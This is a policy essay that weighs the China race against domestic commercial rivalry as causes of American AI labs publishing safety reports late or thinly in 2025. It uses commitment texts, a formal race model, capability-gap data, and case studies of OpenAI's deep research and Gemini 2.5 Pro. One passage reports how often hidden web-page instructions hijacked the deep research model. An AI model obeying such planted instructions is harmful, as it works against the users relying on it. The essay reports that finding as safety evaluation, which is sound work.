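# China or domestic rivals: what drove American AI companies to relax safety practice

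## Two explanations for weaker safety practice at American AI companies

In 2025, several of the American companies that build the most capable AI models published their safety reports late, with little detail, or not at all. Some also rewrote their safety policies to allow themselves to loosen the rules in response to a competitor's conduct. Observers offer two explanations: competition between the United States and China for the lead in AI, and commercial rivalry among American firms such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Both are plausible and people often conflate them, but they lead to different policy advice for governments.

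Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 is a typical case. Google claimed a clear lead over competing models on standard benchmarks but published no safety report with the model, and released a short one three weeks later. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the release with three public promises and suggested that rivalry between the big technology companies and the change of government in Washington might explain the missing report. They did not mention China. Google denies that it broke any promise.

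The best evidence that OpenAI was the reason would be a message from a manager who brought the launch forward because OpenAI was about to release something. Failing that, it would help to find that, over many launches, reports tended to arrive late when a rival's launch was close and on time otherwise. The same kinds of evidence about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, would point to China as the reason. So would signs that Google expected less trouble from the US government because the government was worried about China.

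Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said that Gemini 2.5 was an "experimental" release and that a report would come with the production version, as TIME recounted in August 2025. In that explanation, she mentioned no rival, American or Chinese. The launch post, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), has charts that compare the model with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its text does not mention China. This is weak evidence for domestic rivalry, because a launch post is an advertisement, and advertisers pick the comparisons that matter to customers.

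### What the companies had promised

System cards, which Google calls model cards, come up throughout the dispute. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, limits and risks. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that model cards are meant to provide essential information about a model, including its known limitations and safety performance. Outsiders have few other ways to find out whether a company tested a model properly. According to Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and nobody outside Google could tell whether its supposedly better model carried the same risk.

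A frontier safety framework is a company's standing policy for all its advanced models. It lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for, a threshold for each, and the safeguards that apply once a model crosses that threshold. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of the policies set conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development. If a company publishes a framework but no system cards, outsiders have no test results to compare with its thresholds.

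The companies made promises about testing and reporting in three places. The earliest date from July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called for them to red-team major new models by having testers inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm. They were also to publish a report for every significant public release, including the safety evaluations and red-teaming results.

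Two features of the text complicate any later charge of bad faith. It covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company could escape it by calling a new model less than the best. It also set no deadline for the report, so Google could publish three weeks after launch and maintain that it had kept its word. But the text opened with a duty to make sure that products are safe before the public gets them and to publish the results of the assessments, and a report that arrives weeks after the product does little for the people already using it.

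Eight more companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. For the September group, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Elon Musk's company xAI did not sign in any of these rounds. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump's administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the commitments, which had never included any means of monitoring.

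In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a code of conduct with similar contents, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It calls for testing at several points, in particular before deployment, and for transparency reports on all significant new releases. The code is addressed to organisations in general and has no list of signatories, though Nolan and Kahn report that Google was among the companies that committed to comply.

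The promises made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They agreed to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits and to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks, except where the information is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, so one Chinese company had accepted, at least on paper, the same terms as its American competitors.

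A lapse is a single documented case in which a company failed to meet one of these commitments, or one of its own. Signatories and critics can disagree about whether a lapse occurred even when they agree on the dates. For example, Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that sixty lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and asked it to count a model as deployed from the moment the public could use it. Google's "experimental" label implied that deployment came later.

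Compliance was patchy before 2025 as well. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen signatories of the White House commitments on thirty yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights (the files that hold a trained model). A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have done more than it disclosed. Still, if a company had shown nothing on a commitment by 2024 and showed nothing in 2025, there was no visible retreat that year for competition with China or domestic rivals to explain.

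### Three things called relaxation

A company relaxes its safety practice when it does less, or promises less, than before. Journalists use the idea to describe late or missing reports, shorter or less thorough tests, and weaker written commitments. These changes can have different causes, and more than one may occur in a single launch.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two readings of Google's short report, which Kahn and Nolan (2025) describe in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google may not have finished its safety tests when it released the model, or it may have finished them and had a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users. On the first reading, the company cut into its testing, and the obvious explanation is pressure to launch. On the second, it tested as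 before but published less, which secrecy, legal caution or a wish to save work could explain just as well as pressure to launch.

Google said at the time that it had tested the model before release. If so, publishing a report on launch day would have required little more than a few days of writing, which seems unlikely to lose a race against China or OpenAI. Testing could matter more, because a competitor may launch first during any week spent on it. Google told TIME that it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, only after the release. That does not establish what Google did in its own laboratories, or how early the other outside testers had access.

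Written commitments change more slowly, and a company can revise them when no launch is planned. In April 2025 OpenAI amended its framework to let a competitor's earlier releases affect its own decision to release a high-risk model. This competitor clause is direct evidence that the company was thinking about competitors, but it does not establish that any particular competitor prompted the change or that OpenAI has ever acted on the clause. A company can also relax its policy without breaking the promise it made in Seoul, because the Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

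### Domestic rivalry and the China race

Domestic rivalry is competition among American AI companies for users, revenue, staff, investment and standing. The China race is competition between the United States and China, or between their companies, for the lead in AI. The terms used in the debate do not clearly separate the two. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, written after Anthropic loosened its own policy in 2026, describes competitive pressure as growing both among laboratories and between nations, but does not assess how much each contributed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned of "race conditions", which could refer to either.

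China could affect an American laboratory in two ways. One is through the market. A Chinese company's product may draw away the laboratory's customers, push down prices, or lead investors to question the business. The laboratory responds as it would to any competitor, by releasing its own products sooner. This can happen without any action by officials in either country.

On the policy route, fear of falling behind China leads officials to demand less of American companies, and the companies then do less. Supporting this explanation requires showing both that fear of China made the government more lenient and that a given company tested or published less as a result. As background, Nolan and Kahn report that the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's executive order and that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that growth should come before safety. But an administration can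 dislike regulation for reasons unrelated to China, and companies can lobby against it for reasons of their own. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that the companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years. If he is right, the companies were partly responsible for the government's leniency.

Executives can also cite China to justify a decision, whether or not China caused it. An executive who wants to release a model early has an obvious motive to do so, because staying ahead of an authoritarian state sounds better in a congressional hearing than staying ahead of OpenAI. The stated reason may still be true, since people sometimes act on the reasons that sound best. But the statement alone is poor evidence of why the company acted, and it needs support from what the company did when nobody was asking for its reasons.

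DeepSeek is hard to assign to one explanation because it is both a commercial competitor and, to many Americans, a symbol of a rival state. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American systems and that anyone could download. Two months later, Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5* described Google's model as beating both DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and noted that DeepSeek had launched a new model earlier the same day. The timing of Google's release is therefore consistent with either explanation.

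If a Google manager had hurried the launch because of DeepSeek, whether China was the cause would depend on how the manager would have reacted to the same model, at the same price and on the same day, from Mistral, a French company. If the manager would have hurried just as much, DeepSeek mattered as a competitor and its nationality did not affect the decision. If the manager would not have hurried for the French model, something about China mattered in addition to the product. The same release may also have alarmed officials in Washington, and so have started the policy route. DeepSeek could therefore have had an effect as a competitor, as a Chinese company and through policy, all at once.

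### What it takes to be a cause

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. For example, a woman misses her train after her alarm clock fails. She would have caught the train if the alarm had rung, so the failure is a but-for cause of her missing it.

A contributing cause helps produce an outcome alongside other factors, whether or not the outcome would have happened without it. For example, a runner with a cold might finish a marathon on a hot day half an hour slower than usual, with the heat and her cold each adding some of that time. Without the heat, she would still have been slower than usual, but by less.

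An outcome is overdetermined when two factors are each enough to produce it. For example, a couple might each buy milk on the way home without knowing that the other is doing the same. They would have had milk the next morning even if one of them had forgotten, so neither purchase is a but-for cause. It would still be wrong to conclude that the milk got there without anyone buying it.

Perhaps competition with OpenAI was enough to make Google launch in March without a report, and DeepSeek only made it launch a week sooner. In that case, DeepSeek contributed to the hurry, but the report would have been missing anyway. Or perhaps each competitor was enough by itself, and removing either one would have changed nothing. Because of this second possibility, China may share the blame even if the laboratories would cut corners without a Chinese AI industry. People often cite that premise to clear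 China, but it shows only that Chinese competition was not necessary, and it might still have been sufficient. The same reasoning applies to American competition. A single launch under both pressures cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody can observe what Google would have done with one pressure removed. Companies that face one pressure much more than the other provide better evidence, as do periods when one pressure eases.

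If domestic rivalry led American companies to relax safety practice, governments could remove that pressure with a rule that binds every American developer. Each company fears losing ground while it waits for its tests to finish, but no company would fall behind another if all of them had to wait. Tegmark's complaint to Axios rests on this reasoning. He argues that the race might not have escalated as it did if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. California has made a start with Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

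If China is the cause, the same rule could still force a company to publish its report, but the pressure would remain. If that pressure comes through the market, American companies would bear a burden that a Chinese competitor could avoid, at least in markets outside American jurisdiction, and they would have a continuing reason to seek exemptions. If it comes through policy, the fear that weakened the old demands would also work against the new rule, first in Congress and later at the agency that enforces it. The rule would need something more, such as an agreement with China or a lead large enough for American companies to accept the delay. Overdetermination would be the most discouraging case for a legislator, who could end the domestic race completely and find that the Chinese one was enough to keep the tests short. If China is only a justification, a rule for American companies would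 be enough, and the main obstacle would be the warning that it would give China the lead.

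## What race models predict for near and distant rivals

If a company briefly delays a launch for more testing, a competitor a few weeks behind can take advantage, but one half a year behind cannot. The distant competitor may care more about winning, though, and take bigger risks to do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple mathematical model in which both the distance between competitors and their desire to win affect safety.

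In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works, so a winner that chose *s* = 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

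Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the race model assumes a disaster hurts every competitor equally. That assumption fits a global catastrophe better than it fits most of what could go wrong with an AI model in 2025. If a poorly tested AI model helps a stranger make a weapon, the developer bears only part of the harm, so it has less reason to be careful than a team in the race model.

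None of this proves that competition makes companies careless. Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions slow development, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also takes it as a central assumption that racers give up some safety for an advantage. If the assumption is true, the Armstrong model is useful for working out which of two rivals matters more.

### When every team knows who is ahead

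The prediction depends on what the teams know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues work out three cases. The case in which everyone knows every team's capability is closest to the AI industry, because public benchmarks rank a new model within days of its launch.

Suppose the leader is ahead of a single follower by a gap *D* and has chosen a safety level *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, in which case the follower gets 1 − *e*. Losing is therefore worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to the follower. If the follower instead cuts its own precautions until it wins, winning is worth its remaining safety level. It will therefore cut its safety level as far as (1 − *e*) × *s* but no further, since below that point it would rather lose.

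The leader stays in front if its score is at least as high as the follower's score after those cuts:

*c* − *s* ≥ (*c* − *D*) − (1 − *e*) × *s*

This simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. A leader can afford a safety level of *D*/*e*, or total safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

The enmity in this formula is the follower's. The leader's fear of losing does not matter, because even a leader that did not care who won would rather win at *D*/*e* than lose to a follower that had taken fewer precautions. When an American company leads, the relevant enmity is therefore how badly the Chinese developer wants to win. American politicians who warn about China, however, mostly talk about how terrible it would be for America to lose.

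Public rankings tend to make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.5, the formulas give a 75% chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 83% if both teams know both. With five teams and public capabilities, the chance rises to 92%, because the second team is likely to be closer to the first when there are more teams.

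Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity and mention varying it only as a possible refinement. But this is easy to do when capabilities are public. Each rival puts a separate ceiling of *D*/*e* on the leader's safety. The leader has to stay below all of these ceilings to win, so the lowest one limits how safe it can be.

### A worked example

Suppose an American leader has one American rival and one Chinese rival, with invented numbers for each. The American rival is 0.1 behind and has an enmity of 0.3, which limits the leader's safety to 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The Chinese rival is 0.4 behind and has an enmity of 1, which limits it to 0.40. The leader chooses the lower limit, 0.33. The table shows what happens if one or both rivals disappear, first with these numbers and then with the Chinese rival only 0.1 behind.

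| Rivals of the American leader | Leader's safety, China 0.4 behind | Leader's safety, China 0.1 behind |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| American only | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chinese only | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When China is 0.4 behind, removing it from the race changes nothing, and removing the American rival raises safety only slightly. When China is 0.1 behind, removing it raises safety from 0.10 to 0.33, and removing the American rival changes nothing.

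In the first case, removing China would not change the leader's level of safety, and removing domestic rivalry would raise it by only 0.07. With no rivals at all, the leader would have been completely safe. Either rival alone is enough to remove most of the leader's precautions, so the loss of safety is close to fully overdetermined.

The example also shows how much safety a law could achieve. If the US government required a safety level of 0.40 from American companies, the leader could comply and still win. If it required 0.50, the Chinese rival could win by dropping all its precautions. The usual argument that regulation would give China the lead is therefore correct in the model whenever the American lead is small enough.

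The closest rival sets the limit unless a more distant one has enough enmity to make up for the distance. Here China is four times as far behind as the American rival but has only 3.3 times the enmity, so the American rival matters more.

### How far behind the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These figures somewhat exaggerate the rivalry between companies because they count models, and a new leader can come from the same company as the last one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for instance, OpenAI's o1 comes directly after OpenAI's o1-mini.

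No Chinese company took part in these exchanges. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly tied at the top of the index. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. Google's and Meta's best models scored about 155, and xAI's best scored 148.9. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.2. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Anthropic was about a week behind OpenAI, and Alibaba was about seven months behind. The margins of error are several points wide, so it was uncertain which of the top two was ahead.

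Chinese developers were much closer to some American companies. Meta was only about five weeks ahead of Alibaba, and four Chinese developers had models that scored higher than xAI's.

The comparison is less lopsided for March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Google was then about 2 points, or seven weeks, ahead of OpenAI's o1 on Epoch AI's figures, and about 5 points, or four months, ahead of DeepSeek's R1 on Epoch AI's earlier table. DeepSeek was therefore between two and three times as far behind as OpenAI. OpenAI would have put the tighter limit on Google's safety if the enmities were equal, but DeepSeek would have done so with the enmities in the worked example. So the measured gaps favour domestic rivalry as the explanation for that launch only if DeepSeek was not much more determined to win than OpenAI.

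Chinese developers may not be so determined. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from late 2025, describes China's strategy as "fast follow". Under this strategy, China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind while it learns to make better chips, and it hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. A country with that plan would have low enmity in the race to build the best model. The essay makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek.

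Many published figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. The best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, but Qwen3.7-Max is Chinese and closed, and OpenAI has released an open-weight model, so these figures don't directly measure the gap between China and the US. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. (At 14 points a year, 8 points would be seven months, so conversions between points and months are rough.) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that two open-weight Chinese models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of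 2025. But the gap did not keep shrinking on every measure, as the October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability.

Estimates for a single Chinese model can differ just as much. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it appeared to be two months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results and included some non-public tests, which are harder to train for. *How far behind are open models* similarly concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

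At the other extreme, Stanford University called the gap between the two countries "effectively closed" in its AI Index, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Stanford reported that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and that the countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The claim about trading the lead contradicts Epoch AI's finding, presumably because the two groups rank models by different tests. But a small gap in scores can still mean a long delay. On Epoch AI's index, Qwen3.7-Max was only 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro but about seven months behind.

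America's lead in computing power is larger. Astral Codex Ten puts it at about ten to one, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. It also cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026, or 10 times as much if chip smuggling continued. But companies differ in how much they get out of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used almost ninety times as much computation to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, and the two models scored about the same.

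### What the gaps mean for safety

A seven-month lead may be large or small in the model, depending on how long the precautions take. The unit of *D* is the time a team would save by going from total safety to none. If total safety adds ten months, a seven-month lead is 0.7. If it adds three months, the lead is more than 2, and the leader can be completely safe and still finish first.

So a Chinese rival seven months behind does not affect an American leader, even at an enmity of 1, unless full precautions take more than seven months. An American rival one week behind, with an enmity of 0.3, affects the leader once those precautions take more than about three weeks. For comparison, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late.

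The strongest reply is that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI completely safe, and learning how could take many years. If safety means complete safety, a seven-month lead is tiny and a Chinese rival could matter a great deal. The China race therefore gives companies a much better reason to refuse a long pause than to skip a report or a few weeks of tests.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the testing and disclosure rules in recent American bills would add 1% to the cost of training a model, and perhaps 2% with the next round of demands. A 2% increase would reduce a tenfold lead over China in computing power to about 9.8 times, while letting China buy advanced American chips would reduce it to about two times. The 1% is a guess based on the budgets of two testing organisations and conversations with people at AI companies, but it would have to be many times too low to change the comparison.

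### Where the model may be wrong

The model assumes a finish line, which AI competition may not have. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a country could win a military race for good only by permanently disabling its opponent, and that in the commercial market, customers can easily switch models. If they are right, a company that cuts corners on safety gains a lead of a few weeks. That lead may help a company attract customers or raise money, but it is worth much less to a country that wants lasting dominance.

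AI that improves itself could make a lead permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage, and finds that competitors deploy early however bad the shared catastrophe would be, even though standard economic theory suggests delaying risky investments that cannot be undone. People who expect a permanent winner should therefore take the China race more seriously as a cause of relaxed safety practice than people who expect the lead to keep changing hands.

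The model also wrongly treats the gap as fixed, since followers learn from leaders. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later, and Arbel and Tokson think o1 helped by proving that the approach was worth pursuing. They also cite Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for training their own.

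If releases help followers, a company that mainly feared China would have reason to build quickly and release slowly, while one that mainly feared losing customers to OpenAI would have to release quickly. Rushed public launches, which critics complained about in 2025, seem to fit the second motive better. The argument is not decisive, since one goal of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan is for America to have the world's largest AI ecosystem, which requires getting products to users.

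The model also assumes that safety never helps a team to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that good rules can attract investment and speed up development, although much of the research it draws on is about environmental regulation. Customers may well pay for an AI model that is reliable and keeps their data private. They are less likely to pay for tests of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Competition could therefore improve some kinds of safety while weakening those that customers do not notice.

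Customers also care about price, so a less capable Chinese model can still take business from an American company. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the Chinese models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If so, Chinese competition for customers should have put less pressure on American companies in 2025 than in 2026, apart from any alarm R1 caused among investors and managers.

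Finally, people act on how large they believe the gap is. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) noted that it ranked third in the world on one independent index. Two days after the announcement, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (Axios, 2026) said that China's other prominent models had recently closed the gap too. The following week, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

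In the worked example, a leader that believed China was 0.1 behind, when the true gap was 0.4, would needlessly cut its safety from 0.33 to 0.10. AI companies can test Chinese models themselves, so they are less likely to make this mistake than members of Congress, who rely on press reports and what companies tell them. Exaggerated fears are therefore more likely to affect safety through policy than through companies' own judgments of the gap.

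Arbel and Tokson believe the idea of a race with China weakens safety, either by creating real pressure or by giving companies a "convenient alibi". They expect that without it, normal competition would leave developers enough time to test. That is plausible if domestic rivalry is mild, but it is false in the first version of the worked example, where the American rival alone keeps safety at 0.33.

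### What each explanation predicts

The model does not include a government, so its predictions cover only domestic rivalry and the market route. The predictions for the policy route follow from how that route is defined.

| Evidence | Domestic rivalry | China, market route | China, policy route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch dates | Lapses cluster around launches by the closest American rival | Lapses cluster around strong or cheap Chinese releases | Lapses follow changes in what officials demand, whoever is launching |
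| Documents | Internal messages name American companies | Internal messages name Chinese companies, their prices or the customers they took | Companies drop precautions after officials stop asking for them, and give that as a reason |
| Rhetoric | Executives talk about American rivals to staff and investors, even if they talk about China to officials | Executives talk about Chinese rivals to staff and investors as well as to officials | Officials cite China before they weaken a demand |
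| Differences among companies | Companies in the closest contests relax most, including foreign ones that compete for the same customers | Companies whose customers could switch to a Chinese model relax most | Companies under US jurisdiction relax, and similar companies elsewhere do not |

If China is only a justification for relaxing safety practice, executives should mention it more often when a bill is pending than when a Chinese company launches a product, and the companies that mention it most should be no more careless than the others. An executive who sincerely fears China should support measures that slow China down, such as chip export limits, even when they cost the company money.

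A competitor clause would help to separate the explanations only if it singled out American or Chinese developers.

The model also predicts that companies just behind the leader will be more careless than the leader itself. In the worked example, the American rival is willing to cut its safety to 0.23, compared with 0.33 for the leader. A company that is too far behind to win even with no precautions gains nothing by dropping them. If such a company is careless anyway, the race for first place is a poor explanation. The company may be competing for a lower place or may not care much about safety.

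Launch dates need the most caution because launches are so frequent. If American rivals released a major model exactly every seven weeks, six out of seven days would fall within three weeks of a release. Most reports, late or on time, would then seem to coincide with a rival's launch.

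## The 2025 lapses and the launches around them

Critics complained most about four releases in 2025. OpenAI launched its deep research tool in February and published the system card 23 days later. Google took 22 days to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's card for Llama 4 had little detail, and OpenAI never published one for GPT-4.1. If a particular rival's launches caused these lapses, those launches should be closer in date to the lapses than to the releases whose reports came out on time.

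### Deep research

Deep research is a tool in ChatGPT that spends up to half an hour searching the web and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month. The tool ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. Mowshowitz (2025), in *We're in Deep Research*, pointed out that OpenAI had published a system card for the smaller o3-mini two days earlier but released a version of the full o3 without one.

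OpenAI responded the next day in a note added to its launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025). It wrote that it had tested the model, rated it a medium risk, and would publish a system card when it gave access to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. It did both on 25 February, keeping its 3 February promise. Whether it kept its White House promise depends on whether a $200 product counts as a public release. Mowshowitz thought it counted, because anyone could pay the $200.

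OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) contained information that the first customers could have used. One risk was that a web page might contain hidden instructions for the model. In one of the tests with images, this kind of attack succeeded in 5 of 27 trials before OpenAI added protections and in 1 of 38 afterwards. According to the card, OpenAI did its main safety tests before the launch and tested selected risks further in the following weeks, so Pro subscribers were already using the tool during some of the testing.

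OpenAI's defence was that deep research did not require a system card because it was released only to Pro subscribers. But Operator, a tool that uses a web browser on the customer's behalf, was also limited to Pro subscribers when it launched ten days earlier, on 23 January, and OpenAI published a system card for it the same day. OpenAI (2025) again published a card when GPT-4.5 came out as a "research preview" on 27 February. An unplanned hurry would explain why deep research was the exception.

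### Altman's promise to bring releases forward

The case for China as the source of that hurry begins with DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January. A week later, some technology and energy shares fell sharply on the news that a Chinese model could match American ones for less money, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). That night Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on X and promised much better models. The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* quotes him in full, including "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward.

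OpenAI released deep research six days after Altman's post. Mowshowitz thought the obvious impression was that OpenAI had rushed it out because of R1, to change what people were talking about, but he stressed that nobody, including OpenAI, had confirmed this.

The dates are consistent with this explanation. The system card came out about three weeks after deep research launched. That delay would have occurred if OpenAI had planned to release both in late February, then decided after R1 to launch the tool at once while the people writing the card kept to their old schedule.

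But Altman did not name the releases he had in mind. He also wrote that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue with its research plans, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'*. OpenAI's next three major launches were o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5, and only deep research launched without a system card.

The o3-mini launch is the most useful of the three for judging R1's effect, because both were cheap reasoning models and a customer might choose between them. If R1 made OpenAI careless, this launch should show it. Altman had written on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini was finished and would launch in about two weeks. OpenAI launched it exactly two weeks later, with a system card. R1 may have affected the price or how widely OpenAI offered the model, but it apparently did not change the date.

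Deep research also had an American competitor. Google already offered a Gemini tool, also called Deep Research, that searched the web and wrote reports. OpenAI's launch post compares the new tool's score on a hard exam with scores for R1 and for models from Google, Anthropic and xAI, so the post doesn't help identify a single rival.

If R1 was the reason for the hurry, OpenAI could have been worried about losing business to a competitor or about America losing to China. Altman's post is good evidence for the first explanation and gives no support to the second. He praised what DeepSeek could deliver for the price and called it "invigorating to have a new competitor", but he did not mention China. An equally good and cheap French model might well have prompted the same post.

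### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 2 April, a week after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn). It had already opened the "experimental" model to everyone in the Gemini app, where it was first offered only to subscribers paying $19.99 a month. 9to5Google called that change, made on 29 March, four days after the launch, rather unexpected. TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions and quoted a Google post about wanting to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

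Google was in a hurry to reach consumers that week. On the day Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI added a much better image generator to ChatGPT, and people filled social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company. The publication Transformer wrote that the image generator had stolen Google's thunder. Opening Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users looks like an attempt to regain some attention, although Google did not give that reason.

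In the first model card, published on 16 April, Google said it had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. It added results on 28 April, 34 days after the launch. In a version dated 9 May, Google reported that the model had reached an internal warning level for hacking, which the company sets well below the level it considers dangerous. In one set of hacking tasks, the model solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

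In the May card, Google also wrote that tests of its previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Its framework allows it to rely on earlier tests in this way. Google tests at regular intervals and after exceptional improvements, and the gap between the warning level and the dangerous level is supposed to cover the time between tests. So Google may have launched Gemini 2.5 Pro based on the older model's results and finished testing the new model afterwards.

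Other evidence about the testing is mixed. Google's statement of 2 April mentioned two kinds of test before release, neither of them for dangerous capabilities. But the April card lists dangerous capability tests directly below a sentence about evaluations that Google ran "prior to release". The May card has almost the same sentence without the phrase "prior to release". The omission could be ordinary editing, because the May card covers two versions of the model.

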